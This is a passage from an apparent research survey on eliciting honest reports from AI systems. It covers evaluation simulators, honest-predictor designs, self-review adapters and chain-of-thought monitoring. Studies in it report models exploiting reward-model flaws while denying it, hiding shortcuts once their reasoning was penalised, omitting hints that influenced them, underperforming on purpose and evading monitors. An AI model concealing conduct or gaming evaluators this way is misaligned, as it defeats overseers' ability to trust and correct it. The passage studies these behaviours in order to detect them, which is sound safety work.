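Random mistakes by the evaluator do little harm. If an evaluator mislabels a random 10% of cases, the agent cannot predict which ones, so it does best by giving the true answer and collecting the reward 90% of the time. But if the mistakes follow a pattern the agent can learn, it does best by repeating them. For example, an evaluator who always mistakes good fakes for diamonds will reward an agent for calling them diamonds. Friedl and colleagues prove that in such cases every agent that performs optimally in training will give the evaluator's answer instead of its own. They call such an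 agent an *evaluation simulator*. The theorem covers almost all environments in which the best answer depends on the state of the world and the answer affects only the reward.

Christiano and colleagues had suggested ways to reduce such mistakes. For example, developers could penalise an answer only if people were confident that some alternative was better, and another AI could point out reasons for doubt. Developers could also recheck the few examples that most strongly push training towards the simulator. The tolerable error rate depends on how much data the reporter needs. If it can learn to translate from 10,000 examples, an error rate well below one in 10,000 should be acceptable, as long as training favours the translator when the data are perfect.

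### Why perfect feedback is not enough

The main theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes at all in training. The proof has four steps:

1. The evaluator is right in every training situation but would be wrong in at least one other.
2. In training, an agent that aims to give the most probably true answer and one that aims to agree with the evaluator therefore have the same optimal answers.
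3. Both agents perform as well as possible in training, but they answer differently in the situation where the evaluator is wrong.
4. If the training method is indifferent between equally capable agents, it may produce the one that agrees with the evaluator.

A method is *indifferent* between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. This is the theorem's main assumption. Given it, the only thing left to show is that the evaluation simulator is as capable in training as the honest agent.

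Friedl and colleagues summarise their result as showing that no training method based only on behaviour can guarantee honesty. But a method that evaluates agents only by their behaviour can still favour some for other reasons, such as simple networks being easier to find. If developers knew that their method favoured honest agents in this way, the method would not be indifferent, and the theorem would not apply.

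Economists' methods for rewarding honesty solve a different problem. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, people do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This works because the auctioneer hands over the object. But the vault's owners want honest answers after training has ended, when the AI gains and loses nothing by what it reports.

### Questions that do not fit the AI's model

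The theorem assumes shared variables, so even a training method that avoided the theorem's conclusion would leave another problem unsolved. If an opaque AI's model has no variable for diamond, the AI has no most probable value to report, and the definition of honesty doesn't apply.

Christiano and colleagues avoid part of it by considering only questions whose answers would be clear to anyone who understood what had happened. Suppose an AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, and someone asks whether a chair is the same one they sat on a minute ago. If the chair has stood there the whole time, the AI should answer "yes", even though nothing in its model stays the same. If someone has swapped the chair for a copy, the AI should answer "no", even though the chair looks the same. The AI has to distinguish these two explanations for the chair's unchanged appearance, even if it has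 no concept of a chair.

The approach becomes less clear when the human concept is poor. Suppose people think that flu comes from "miasma", or bad air, while the AI's model contains viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI might reasonably say that miasma was present, because viruses cause the pattern of illness that people attribute to miasma. But that answer would be wrong if a poisoner had chosen the ten guests from a list.

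This limited kind of reporter might not mention events that people have no concepts for. Christiano and colleagues imagine tiny machines in Bob's brain that influence which number he picks between 1 and 10. People expect no explanation of his choice beyond chance, so the reporter may answer "chance". But if machines had replaced the part of his brain that remembers capital cities, the reporter would be wrong to say that he named Paris because he had learned it at school.

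Such gaps leave room for manipulation. An advertisement might subtly influence someone so that five years later they decide to spend their life making paperclips, with nothing visibly going wrong in between. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing the futures that would follow from many different advertisements. If the person cares about paperclips in only one of those futures, the advertisement that led to it is suspect, even if nobody can explain how it worked. They present this as a rough idea, and it would require the AI to answer questions about events that never happen.

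### Whether translation requires human values

An argument about repeated training raises the puzzle of how plain factual examples could teach an AI about human values. Suppose a training method guaranteed that its reporter would never answer "yes" when the truth was "no", and would correctly answer "yes" in at least one case beyond those that people could label. Developers could repeatedly add the new case to the training data and rerun the method. If this never stalled, the reporter would eventually cover every case, however strange.

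But how far to extend a concept depends on what people want from it. A surgical plan might turn a pet dog into its own mirror image. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because its body could not use any food on Earth. The same change would not harm a diamond. To extend "healthy" and "diamond" correctly, the reporter would apparently have to know what people value in dogs and diamonds, although its training data contained only plain facts. The argument's proponents suspect that no method can offer both guarantees, but they have not proved it.

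Critics object that repeating the method cannot create information, because each new label is the method's own guess. The risk of a mistake also grows with each round. If every round is 99% reliable and the errors are independent, the chance of completing 100 rounds without a mistake is about 37%. Proponents reply that the original data might already contain enough information, in which case the rounds only work out its consequences. But that reply weakens their own puzzle, since the information about values would then have come from the factual examples.

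The repetition might also make little progress. Each round needs AI models that have computed whatever the next cases require, and such models may not always be available. Even if the rounds could continue forever, the improvements could be trivial, for example if each round only taught the reporter to handle a slightly longer video.

Another objection is that the reporter doesn't have to answer every question. It could reply "unclear" about strange cases, and the AI could choose plans that clearly keep the diamond safe. The proponents answer that recognising a strange case takes some knowledge of human values. Carrying a dog across a room and turning it into its mirror image are both simple geometric changes, but only the second matters to the dog's owner. A good reporter probably does need to know something about human interests, but that doesn't make the translation impossible to learn,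 because the AI can get this knowledge from sources other than the labelled examples, such as writing about dogs. The owner could also ask a factual question, such as whether the dog will be able to eat.

### Whether the worst case is typical

Christiano and colleagues considered it plausible that training on easy questions would be enough to produce honest answers, because the predictor has already worked out what is happening and translating its conclusions may be the most natural way to answer. They did not claim that ordinary training would usually produce a human simulator. They studied the worst case because they feared that a method that works for AI systems at a human level might fail soon after systems pass that level, with little warning, and because they could test ideas much faster on paper than in experiments.

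These are sensible reasons for choosing a research problem, but an overseer has to judge one particular AI. A training method that some possible AI would defeat may still have worked on this one. However, the reporter's perfect score is no evidence of honesty, since both kinds of reporter would achieve it. Any confidence in the reporter must come from reasons to expect training to favour the honest kind.

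There are reasons to expect either a direct translator or a human simulator. A direct translator can reuse what the predictor has worked out, and probe experiments have found correct answers inside models that were about to give wrong ones. But an AI that predicts human behaviour already contains much of what a human simulator needs, especially if it is a language model, which learns to predict what people would say from vast amounts of human writing. Some developers try to influence which one training produces. For example, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under oversight of varying quality so that it can later answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it.

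### A predictor designed to be honest

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose to build honesty into the design. Their predictor is "disinterested" in the sense that its training gives it no stake in what its predictions bring about. The design works roughly as follows:

1. Software rewrites the training data to separate facts from reports. If a guard wrote "the diamond is safe", the data record that the guard wrote this, along with details such as the date. Only things like direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs count as facts.
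2. For each report, the system must consider the plain statement, "the diamond is safe", as a possible explanation of why someone made the report.
3. Training pushes the predictor towards the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give these statements. It never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world.
4. Users ask about the plain statement. A guardrail withholds the answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would increase the risk of harm too much.

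In the SmartVault, "Is the diamond there?" and "Would a person say that the diamond is there?" would become separate questions, and the owners could ask the one they meant. But wording the questions differently doesn't guarantee that the predictor will treat them differently. Where no measurement reveals the truth, it might still treat "the diamond is safe" as meaning "a careful person would conclude that the diamond is safe".

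Bengio and colleagues expect the AI to learn the intended meaning because facts explain reports more simply. A single theft can explain what the guard, the owner and the insurer all write. The researchers treat this as an assumption to be tested. It relies on a bias towards simple explanations, so ARC's complexity counterexample is relevant. If the AI's model of the world is detailed enough, predicting what people would conclude could be simpler than translating the fact into human terms. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to predictors that are not agents, and give an earlier version of this design as an example. The software for rewriting the data is still only a list of requirements.

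The paper also argues that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, even before it reaches the right probabilities. Under certain conditions,

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger on many separate questions in a coordinated way. They expect C to be small because training never rewards harmful effects.

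The case for a tiny R is weaker if the predictor's ontology differs from ours. One mistranslated concept could cause matching errors on thousands of questions without any scheme. For example, a predictor that interpreted "diamond" as "passes the probe" would approve every batch of moissanite. The bound also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by missing data. If nothing in the data suggested that a camera could be faulty, the predictor might honestly report that a stolen diamond was safe.

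Bengio and colleagues discuss ELK directly. Their system can explain a prediction by listing intermediate statements in ordinary language, and the predictor gives each statement a probability that feeds into the final answer. A made-up explanation would therefore tend to produce inconsistent probabilities, which training penalises. They acknowledge that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because the network might contain beliefs it cannot express in such statements. An AI with an unfamiliar ontology is especially likely to have such beliefs.

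## Experiments on models' reports and written reasoning

An AI might fail to report a fact because it has learned to withhold it, even though it represents the fact much as a person would. Or it might represent the fact in terms that match no human words, and training it to be willing to report would not necessarily teach it to translate them. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) includes both difficulties, but almost all experiments on present models have tested willingness.

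### Split personality training

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, taught language models to review their own answers in a second, more candid voice. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers the user as usual.
2. Software switches on an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, and inserts a sentence asking for an honest review.
3. The adapted model writes the review and ends it with "pass" or "fail".
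4. Software deletes the review from the conversation and switches the adapter off.

The adapter is off whenever the model answers a user, so developers can make the reviewer as suspicious as they like without affecting the answers.

To produce training examples, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write tasks with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one that invited misconduct, for example by telling a model not to upset the author of an essay it was assessing. Claude then wrote the review that the adapter should learn to give. Because Claude could compare the model's responses to both sets, it had better evidence of misconduct than an ordinary reader. The researchers collected 28,321 examples from six models on 11 topics, including flattery and fabricated statistics.

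The main test used a public copy of the model with a planted objective. This model exploits invented flaws in reward models and has learned never to admit it. One such flaw is a preference for answers that mention countries' populations in brackets. Such an answer looks harmless to anyone who hasn't heard of the flaw.

| Reviewer | Exploitative answers it failed | Clean answers it passed |
|---|---|---|
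| The model without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama model | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| The same, with no training on related topics | 96.3% | 95.6% |

The ordinary Llama model had no information about the invented flaws but still caught almost half of the exploitative answers, presumably because they read oddly. Training it to review answers might have raised that figure even without information about the flaws, so the table alone doesn't show how much the adapter relied on the model's knowledge of them. The written reviews are better evidence because they often named the particular flaw, and many cited a fictional Oxford study that a reader could not have guessed from the answer.

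Turning on the adapter also slightly changes the activations the model computes for the earlier conversation. When the researchers prevented this, so that the model reviewed its answer using the exact activations that produced it, average accuracy fell from 96% to 85% or 87%, depending on the training data. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from evaluating the answer afresh.

False alarms would also be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where exploitative answers would be rarer than the 50% in the test. If only 1% of answers were exploitative, about 83% of the adapter's warnings would be wrong.

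The method did badly on fabricated statistics unless the training included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model represents what it is doing when it flatters someone, but may not represent a number it makes up as false. If they are right, making the model more willing to disclose cannot help with fabricated statistics, because it has nothing to disclose.

On a smaller model, the adapter outperformed linear probes on topics missing from the training data, with 90.6% accuracy against 81.0%. It is vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, however, and an automated attacker that targeted the reviewer directly needed about four attempts to make it approve a harmful answer. Dietz and colleagues also note that they trained only on short English conversations, took most of their figures from one model, and have not tested a model that pretends to share its developers' values.

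### Other trained admissions

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single adapter to make a model report its lasting habits instead of reviewing one answer at a time. They made hundreds of versions of the same model, each with a known habit, such as introducing errors when asked to fix spelling, and trained the adapter to make any version describe its own habit. They then attached it to models with habits that were not in its training.

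On *AuditBench*, an AI investigator using the adapter identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. Sheshadri and colleagues had measured 58.0% for their own best tool, so the adapter's actual lead may be smaller.

The adapter also revealed 16 of the 52 habits of the model with the planted objective. Without the adapter, that model reported only two. But the adapter's reports never included the objective that connected the habits. Dietz and colleagues' adapter, used on the same public model, often mentioned the reward model. Shenoy and colleagues trained their adapter to report one habit per model, which may have taught it to identify separate habits rather than a common cause.

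These reports can also be false. The adapter described deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of its responses about two models that did underperform, but also in 15.8% of its responses about comparable models that didn't. An overseer could treat a higher rate as a reason to investigate but not rely on a single report.

Larger models gave better reports. Accuracy on new habits rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% with 14 billion, while models without the adapter stayed below 10% at every size. Larger models may therefore hold much information about themselves that they do not report when simply asked.

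Simpler training can also produce admissions. Dietz and colleagues describe how, in 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to add a confession after each answer. They rewarded the confession for honesty, separately from the answer's quality, and the confessions rarely left out misconduct. In the same year, Li and colleagues trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the models then became more willing to admit hidden objectives too.

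In all this work, researchers had planted the secret or could recognise the misconduct, and they could describe it in a sentence. The training also rewarded only the report's text, so Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem still applies wherever the people or models supplying the labels would be wrong.

### Telling the model who is judging

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, published in August 2026, describes a method that uses a flawed evaluator and tells the model about the flaw. During training, each prompt carries a label describing the kind of evaluator that will judge the answer. When the model is in use, the label describes a better evaluator than any in the training data, in the hope that the model will answer to that evaluator's standard.

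In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. The simulated evaluator had a suggestibility s, which determined the reward for agreeing with a wrong sum:

| The user's sum | Reward for "correct" | Reward for "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

In training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5 and the label gave its value. At the end, the label gave a value of zero. The researchers compared this with training without labels and training on randomly shuffled labels.

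| Training | Wrong sums the model accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages for correct labels combine six training runs in which the method worked well and three in which it failed. The nine runs differed only in their random starting point.

This was an easier problem than ELK, as the reward table shows. Whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong sum already earned more than accepting it. The model could learn to be accurate under those labels and then only had to stay accurate at zero. In the SmartVault, by contrast, every available evaluator would mistake a perfect fake for the diamond, so no training label would match the right answer.

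In the other experiment, on political balance, the researchers trained a model only on slanted articles, with labels that named the slant, and then asked it for unbiased writing. Its responses were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without labels. The original model scored 82.0% before the slanted training, so the labels recovered a little under half of the drop. The grader was an AI closely related to the one that wrote the articles, and it may have favoured their style. The researchers present both experiments as small demonstrations with artificial data and simple outputs.

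Anyone can check a one-digit sum, and political balance isn't a hidden fact. The method might still help with translation if the model had a good enough idea of what an ideal evaluator would know, but neither experiment required the model to have such an idea.

### What reasoning can reveal and omit

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, the *chain of thought*, is a second kind of report, although the model doesn't write it to inform anyone. A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each word it produces. When a problem needs more calculation than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as people do with long division. The factory's AI might tell its overseers only that a batch is ready to ship, but write in its chain of thought that the probe can't detect silicon carbide.

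In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one model read another's written reasoning on programming tasks. This could catch cheating far more effectively than watching only the model's actions and outputs. It worked even when the monitor, GPT-4o, was weaker than the model it was watching, OpenAI's o3-mini. OpenAI suggests that reasoning may also help to show a model's goals and its reasons for acting, which are uncertain from outcomes alone.

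But a model's answer depends on more than its reasoning. If x is the prompt and c is the reasoning, the answer is some function

answer = f(x, c),

so something in the prompt can change the answer without any mention in c. Researchers can test for this by slipping a hint into a question and seeing whether a model that follows it says so. In the research behind Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced it only 25% of the time. According to Dietz and colleagues, rewarding the model for correct answers didn't raise this above 28%. The researchers had planted the hints, so they knew exactly what a complete account would have included.

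A model may also misreport its work without planning to. *Why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that the reasoning before a false summary often showed no sign of deception, only a note that it was time to summarise. The model may write false summaries out of a habit of producing plausible ones rather than a decision to deceive. Either way, a monitor that searches the reasoning for deceptive plans would miss them.

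*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and other organisations, describes this kind of monitoring as promising but imperfect and possibly fragile. The researchers asked developers to consider how their decisions might affect such monitoring.

### An accidental experiment at Google

Google later found such an effect in one of its own training runs. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well as its work. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

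Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The 61% refers to words associated with shortcuts. Over the same period, features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts grew at that rate, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end, and the number taken silently rose from 11 to 46. Someone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have thought it had greatly improved, even though its conduct had got worse.

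The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

The penalty reduced the model's tendency to disclose the shortcuts. This didn't require a new concept, since Google's researchers could recognise the shortcuts from the solutions, and at the start the model usually discussed them in ordinary words.

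### How much monitors learn now

*Monitoring Monitorability* measures how useful reasoning is by multiplying two rates:

score = (share of misconduct the monitor catches) × (share of innocent cases it clears).

A monitor that catches 80% of misconduct and clears 95% of innocent cases scores 0.76. One that flags every case scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

OpenAI used this measure in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). When both models reasoned with medium effort, monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on GPT-6 Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in almost every kind of test, mostly because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none. The gap largely closed in several tests when OpenAI compared reasoning of the same length.

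The gap did not close in a test where a patient's stated opinion influenced the model's answer to a health question. Astra's reasoning tended to offer a seemingly independent justification, so a monitor could hardly tell that the opinion had affected the answer. Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than before, but those that saw everything generally did worse.

AISI tested Astra on competition mathematics problems without letting it write out its reasoning. It estimated that Astra could solve, half the time, problems that take humans 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. Even a much smaller increase would matter for oversight, because a monitor can't read reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

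AISI also found that Astra writes in a compressed style, with more phrases whose meaning is unclear. When users told Astra how to write its reasoning, it complied on 93% of AISI's samples, compared with 48% for Sol. As recently as March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had treated the lack of such control as reassuring.

The decline in monitorability has several possible causes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models can do more without written reasoning if their initial training makes them better at predicting text or if their architecture is changed in certain ways. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase their control over what they write. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning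 as they become more intelligent. Astra also uses *recurrent depth*, which sends activations through some layers repeatedly so that the network can compute for longer before writing a word. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports OpenAI's view that recurrent depth has had little effect so far, but expresses doubt that greater capability explains the whole decline.

Developers may be able to reverse some of it. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. Informativeness here means *mutual information*,

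I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C),

where H(Y) is a reader's uncertainty about the output Y, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty left after reading the reasoning C. The method needs no monitor and no labels, so it doesn't penalise the model for mentioning misconduct as Google's run did. It improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning earlier training had made less useful, including one that had learned to evade a monitor.

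However, reasoning can predict an answer without revealing what caused it. If a patient's opinion led the model to recommend a treatment, a purely medical argument for that treatment would still let a reader predict the recommendation perfectly, so it would earn as much reward as an argument that mentioned the opinion.

### What a test of translation would look like

Whether these experiments test a model's willingness to report depends more on how the model learned the answer than on whether researchers knew it, since they must know the answer to score any report. Researchers invented the flaws in reward models and described them in human language, wrote the sums in ordinary digits, and put the hints in the prompt. A model that learned such facts from human words probably represents them in a way that makes them easy to put back into words.

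One experiment by Shenoy and colleagues comes a little closer to translation. They trained nine models to answer harmful requests written in a cipher but behave normally in plain English. Their adapter had not been trained on encrypted text, yet for seven of the nine models it produced at least one report that the model would comply with harmful requests. None of the reports mentioned the cipher. The adapter had to describe behavior the models had learned in cipher, but the models already had the concepts of harm and refusal from English.

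A real test would need a model that knows a fact without ever having learned human terms for it. For the crystal factory, it could work like this:

1. Researchers build a simulated furnace in which they can look up the position of every atom.
2. They train a network to predict the furnace's sensor readings, using gas with and without silicon. The network sees no text, and each reading mixes many physical quantities together.
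3. They check that simple probes cannot find "diamond" or "moissanite" in the network's activations. If they can, the network's categories are too close to human ones for the test to be useful.
4. Other people label stones from runs with pure methane, using only the jeweller's probe. The researchers use these labels to train a reporter that reads the network's activations.
5. They add silicon and ask the reporter about the new stones.
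6. They compare its answers with the simulator's record of the atoms.

The score should count only the stones that the labellers would get wrong. If they were wrong about 200 stones in 1,000, a perfect human simulator would be right about 80% of all the stones but none of those 200. A direct translator would be right about nearly all of those 200.

Two further reporters would help to interpret the result. One would receive the sensor readings but not the network's activations. If it did as well as the original reporter, the original's success would not show that it had translated the network's knowledge. The other would be trained on the true answers for both kinds of stone. If even that reporter failed, the network might not represent the difference, or the reporter might be too simple to find it.

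Nobody appears to have run this experiment in full. Roger and colleagues' work on vault programs and EleutherAI's work with "Alice" and "Bob" each covered part of it. But both started from language models already trained on a great deal of human writing, and both used questions about things that people had put into words.

The main difficulty would be making the network's categories different enough from human ones. People build simulators from human categories, and a network that predicts a simulator well might rediscover them. Researchers could vary how thoroughly the sensors mix different quantities and see whether the reporter's accuracy falls as the network's categories move away from human ones. A steep fall would suggest that success with planted secrets is weak evidence that a reporter would work on an AI whose model of the world is truly unfamiliar.

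## Whether humans and AI systems share concepts

An AI whose model of the world is truly unfamiliar may never exist. If AI systems tend to form the same concepts as people, overseers will mostly have to find those concepts inside the network. The crystal factory's AI could be in any of three situations:

| Situation | What the AI's model is like | What the overseers need |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar code | It has the concept of diamond but stores it as a pattern nobody has identified | A simple ontology map |
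| Extra concepts | It also tracks a regularity in crystal growth that no physicist has named | To learn the new concept |
| No short translation | It uses thousands of overlapping quantities, and an accurate account of how they relate to diamond would be too long to follow | A way to check the AI without following its model |

An AI may share some concepts with humans but not others. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that concepts of everyday objects are likely to stay familiar, because once a system can reliably recognise dogs, there may be no better way to do it than by the features people use. Physics concepts are less likely to stay familiar, since people have replaced many of them since ancient Greece, while their concept of a dog has hardly changed. The essay also expects AI systems to invent specialised concepts for their own activities, just as chess players needed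 the concept of a pawn.

### Natural latents

The alignment researcher John Wentworth is the main proponent of the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. It holds that the structure of the world favours certain concepts, so very different minds will tend to form them. Temperature is an example. A room contains a vast number of air molecules, but predicting the air on one side from the air on the other requires knowing little more than its temperature.

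Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one agent can be sure that another agent's model contains its concept. Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them using different latent variables. Each agent's latent variables account for everything the two parts have in common. A latent variable Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

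1. *Mediation*: for someone who knows Λ, seeing one part gives no further information about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
2. *Redundancy*: either part alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. Measuring any small region gives almost the same temperature, and the detailed motions of molecules in two distant regions have almost nothing in common besides that temperature.

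If Alice's variable is natural, then Bob's latent variables determine its value, whichever ones he uses. Anything that each part reveals on its own must be part of what the two have in common, and Bob's variables account for all of that. Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, so he must be able to work out Alice's variable from each one alone.

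The result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The majority side is usually the same in both batches. Someone who has seen one batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority side, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has, on average, no more than about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side.

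For the overseers' purposes, their own concept only has to meet the redundancy condition. Suppose that a chip from either end of a stone would show whether it is diamond. If the AI's latent variables account for everything the two ends have in common, those variables must determine whether the stone is diamond, even if the ends also share features that the overseers' concept leaves out, such as colour.

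But the theorem doesn't guarantee a short translation. The AI's latent variable could be the position of every atom at one end of the stone. Those positions would determine whether the stone is diamond, but the overseers might not know how to work that out from them. The theorem also requires the AI and its overseers to make the same predictions about the parts in question, and an AI that understands crystals better than they do will sometimes disagree with them.

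The redundancy requirement also fails for facts that leave only one trace. If a thief replaces a diamond with a perfect fake and the only clue is a scratch on the vault door, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the AI's variables will reveal the theft. An AI that hid the evidence of its actions would remove the redundancy that the theorem requires.

### How similar networks are to one another

Experiments can test for convergence more directly. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different data and training objectives are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The paper gives three reasons to expect this: there are fewer ways to do many tasks well than to do a few well, larger networks are better able to find the best solution, and networks tend to favour simple solutions.

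Their main test compares how two networks group the same items. In one version, each item is a picture from Wikipedia with its caption. For each item i, an image network picks out the k most similar pictures, A(i), and a language model picks out the k most similar captions, B(i). The score is the average share that the two lists have in common:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k.

Better language models agreed more closely with image networks, but the score reached only 0.16, meaning that an average of 1.6 of each item's ten nearest neighbours matched. With 1,024 items, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 (10/1,023), so the agreement was well above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

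Other measures compare the overall arrangement of the items. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks get inflated scores on these measures for two reasons. Networks with more numbers in each layer score as more similar even when they are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, so networks with more layers have more chances of a coincidental match.

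To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and found a threshold τ that scores on shuffled data rarely exceed. They then rescaled the real score s, whose maximum is s_max:

corrected score = max[(s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0].

The table shows how strongly similarity to image networks was correlated with a language model's ability, before and after the correction.

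| Measure | What it compares | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Overall arrangement | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall arrangement | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which items are close together | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

More capable networks are therefore more alike in which items they place close together, but there is little evidence that they are more alike in how they arrange the whole set. Gröger and colleagues think this refines the hypothesis rather than refuting it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers still disagree about what the networks are converging to.

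There is also evidence that some differences between networks are only in how they encode the same thing. According to *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026), the hypothesis is that networks reach the same representation "up to some transform", meaning that a mathematical operation would turn one network's version into another's. *Representing Beauty* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers found such transforms between networks without any matched examples. If that worked between an AI's representations and a human's, overseers might not need matched examples to start with. But most tests have used images and text. The factory's AI is most like networks that predict the effects of actions, and according to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have hardly explored whether those networks converge too.

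### Why a high score can hide a difference

Two networks can get a perfect score without having the same concept. Suppose one network groups stones by whether they are diamond and another by whether they pass the jeweller's probe. If the test contains only diamonds, glass and quartz, the two networks will group them identically and could score 1. If 10 of 1,024 stones were moissanite, which passes the probe but isn't diamond, and the networks disagreed completely about the neighbours of those ten but agreed about all the others, the score would still be 0.99. An AI searching for cheap ways to make "diamond" might produce almost entirely stones like those ten.

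Philosophers call a version of this the *disjunction problem*. A state that is active for every diamond might represent diamond, or it might represent "diamond or moissanite". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measuring how representations vary together cannot show which of the two the state represents, and suggests studying how a network uses a representation in its tasks.

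Similarity between AI systems is also only indirect evidence that they resemble people. More directly, Huh and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that language models trained only on text arrange colours much as humans perceive them. But they acknowledge that developers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make networks more human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

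### Reasons to expect foreign concepts

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth gives his best guess at why Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, is more pessimistic than he is. He thinks Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and mostly expects AI systems to have ontologies that are fundamentally alien to ours, "at least in the places which matter". This is Wentworth's account, and Yudkowsky might describe the disagreement differently.

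One argument for this view is that the human description of the world may not be the best one. If so, powerful AI systems could become more like one another and less like us. In an extreme example, an AI predicts everything using quantum field theory. Its developers train it to match a philosopher's judgements, and it learns to do this by predicting the vibrations of the air in her study. When she leaves the room, the vibrations no longer express anyone's judgement, but the AI may keep predicting them.

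An AI that had to predict many people in many places could not rely on the air in one room. It would also lack the computing power to simulate a person as quantum fields, so it would have to use a summary. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited capacity will often use natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for everything two parts of the world have in common. This is a good reason to expect an AI to have some concept of a philosopher, but not to expect its concept to match ours in every unusual case.

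Christiano and colleagues are also concerned about "messy" mismatches, in which no neat rule connects the two ontologies. Physicists can write down a theory that connects atoms to quantum fields. But the factory's AI might have thousands of rules of thumb about gas flow, heat and stones, each of which matches "diamond" only in some conditions. The overseers could understand any one of these rules and still not know what the AI as a whole treats as diamond.

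### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn an AI's extra concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They proceeded as follows:

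1. They collected positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero preferred different moves.
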